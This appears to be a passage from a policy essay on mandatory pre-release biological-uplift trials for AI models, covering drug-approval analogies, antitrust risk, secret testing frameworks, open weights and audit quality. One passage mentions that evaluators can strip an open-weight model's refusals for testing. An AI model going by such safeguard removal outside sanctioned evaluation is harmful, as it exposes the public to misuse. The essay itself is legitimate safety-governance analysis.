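- **Time.** A ten-week wait takes less than 2% of a drug's sales period if the company has 12 years of exclusive sales ahead of it. It takes nearly 40% of the sales period of a model that is competitive for six months.
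- **What changes.** A drug is the same molecule throughout its life. Developers regularly update models, their safeguards and the tools around them, so approval can't last as long.
- **What the trial measures.** A drug trial can often measure whether patients live or recover. An uplift trial has to use harmless proxy tasks, which leaves more room to argue about what the result means.
- **What the company must prove.** A drug company usually has to show that its product has an effect. An AI developer would have to show that any effect is small, so careless work could help it pass unless the pass rule guards against that.
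- **Who bears the risk.** A patient can weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects. The likely victims of a biological attack never agreed to take any risk and may get little benefit from the model.
- **Recall.** A regulator can stop pharmacies from selling a drug. It can't recover model weights that people have downloaded.

These differences mostly support a short approval period and a regulator that can revise its requirements quickly. They also make it unwise to copy the drug system's timetable, in which clinical trials usually take years.

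### When joint action breaks competition law

Competition law restricts some of the agreements that could make trials more common. Sharing the cost of a trial is unlikely to be a problem by itself. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that partners in a joint research venture can face if they have notified the authorities.

Companies take a greater legal risk if they agree with each other to delay products until a trial finishes, because that reduces what customers can buy. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

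Joint safety work can also protect companies from having to improve. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused four carmakers and their trade association of using a joint research agreement to slow the introduction of pollution controls. The defendants settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

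AI developers could do the same if they agreed that nobody would run a more demanding trial than the others. This is a practical concern because the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could reduce the risk by letting an independent body write the standards, publishing the minutes, keeping launch dates and prices out of the discussion, and leaving each company free to do more. If all developers are meant to delay, a public regulator should impose the delay.

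### Tests that nobody else can see

The US government has kept its pre-release framework private. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy too. They have a practical reason to be, since a company can't prepare for a test without seeing its rules.

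ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish the framework so that Congress can use it when writing legislation. This seems reasonable, because the government can disclose which kinds of model it tests, who decides and what can follow from the results without revealing particular questions or weaknesses that it may need to keep secret.

Secrecy also limits the value of the results. If a government finds that a model triples novices' success rate and tells only the developer, rivals with similar models won't know to strengthen their safeguards. The government should at least warn every developer whose model scores as high on relevant benchmarks, and publish the success counts once those developers have had a short time to respond.

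### Foreign developers and open weights

A country can regulate foreign companies that want to do business there. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and its safety duties cover open-weight models that pose systemic risks. But a fine does little to deter a developer with no European office, customers or assets, and people can still download its model.

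Open weights make testing easier. An evaluator can download the model, remove its refusals and run a trial without asking for access. The developer can't alter the version under test or threaten to withhold the next one. A public fund should therefore pay for trials of leading open-weight models even if their developers refuse to contribute.

Other people then have to act on the results. A government could require cloud companies to add safeguards when they host the model, tighten the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, or spend more on detecting outbreaks. None of these steps would stop a determined person from running the model at home.

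California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This exempts small companies, but also a well-funded developer that gives away a powerful model and earns little from it. Duties that apply once a model reaches a set capability, such as an expert-level score on a named biology benchmark, would be harder to avoid.

### How a compulsory trial could become a formality

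A law that required only "an uplift study" would encourage developers to run the cheapest one. A company could recruit five people per arm, too few to reliably detect even a very large effect, then find no significant difference and file the report.

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could decline into a checkbox exercise. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of listed US companies since the Enron scandal. The proposed overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards.

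A body that accredits evaluators could send them a disguised model whose effect on a particular task is already known. An evaluator that repeatedly missed the effect would lose its accreditation. Doing this often with full laboratory trials would cost too much, but a pilot could include it. The body could also publish how many models each evaluator passes, though a high pass rate would not prove that an evaluator is lenient, because it might have received safer models.

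### The case against compulsion

When the Trump administration announced the accord, Vice President Vance made clear that it prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). One practical argument for this approach is speed. The accord's companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.

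Voluntary work is therefore useful in the meantime, but it can't settle what happens when a company leaves or dislikes a result. Developers that favour voluntary trials could address this by writing their commitments into the frameworks that California law already requires them to follow.

**Cost to small developers.** A $10.5 million trial would cost a company with $200 million in annual sales more than 5% of its revenue, but a company with $50 billion in sales only 0.02%. Large companies might welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out. Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude small firms and leave gaps in the market.

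A small company whose model performs like an expert poses much the same danger as a large one, so it should get help paying for a trial rather than an exemption. Few small companies would need their own trial, though, because a company with a weaker model could rely on a satisfactory result for a stronger one. An industry levy could pay for the remaining trials.

**Premature standards.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, argues that the framework's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites the framework doesn't state. A law on uplift trials could have the same problem. Active Site's organisers greatly overestimated how many people in the control group would succeed, so a law based on their estimates would have set the required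 trial size far too low.

Congress should keep such estimates out of the law. It could specify who must take part, who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator must publish and which safeguards apply by default. The regulator could set the tasks, the number of participants and the limit on uplift, and revise them after each trial. For the first two trials, a bad result might require stronger safeguards but not block a release, because the regulator would still be learning how well the trial design worked.

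Waiting for mature standards before requiring any trials could delay those standards, because organisers learn to design trials mainly by running them. At the present rate, there might be at most one large public trial a year.

Companies with the most at stake will try to shape the rules. Semafor and Politico reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a leaked bill from Anthropic is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Company involvement isn't necessarily bad, because legislators need their expertise. But a weak law can be worse than none if it overrides stronger rules or lets a developer claim that it has met the official standard.

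**Models that never reach the public.** If the duty to test begins at release, a company can avoid it by keeping its best model for its own staff. That model could still help an employee, or someone who stole it, do harm. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, but an eight-week trial before any employee could use a model would stop much ordinary development, including work on its safeguards. A better rule would let a small, monitored group use the model first and require a trial before most of the company got access.
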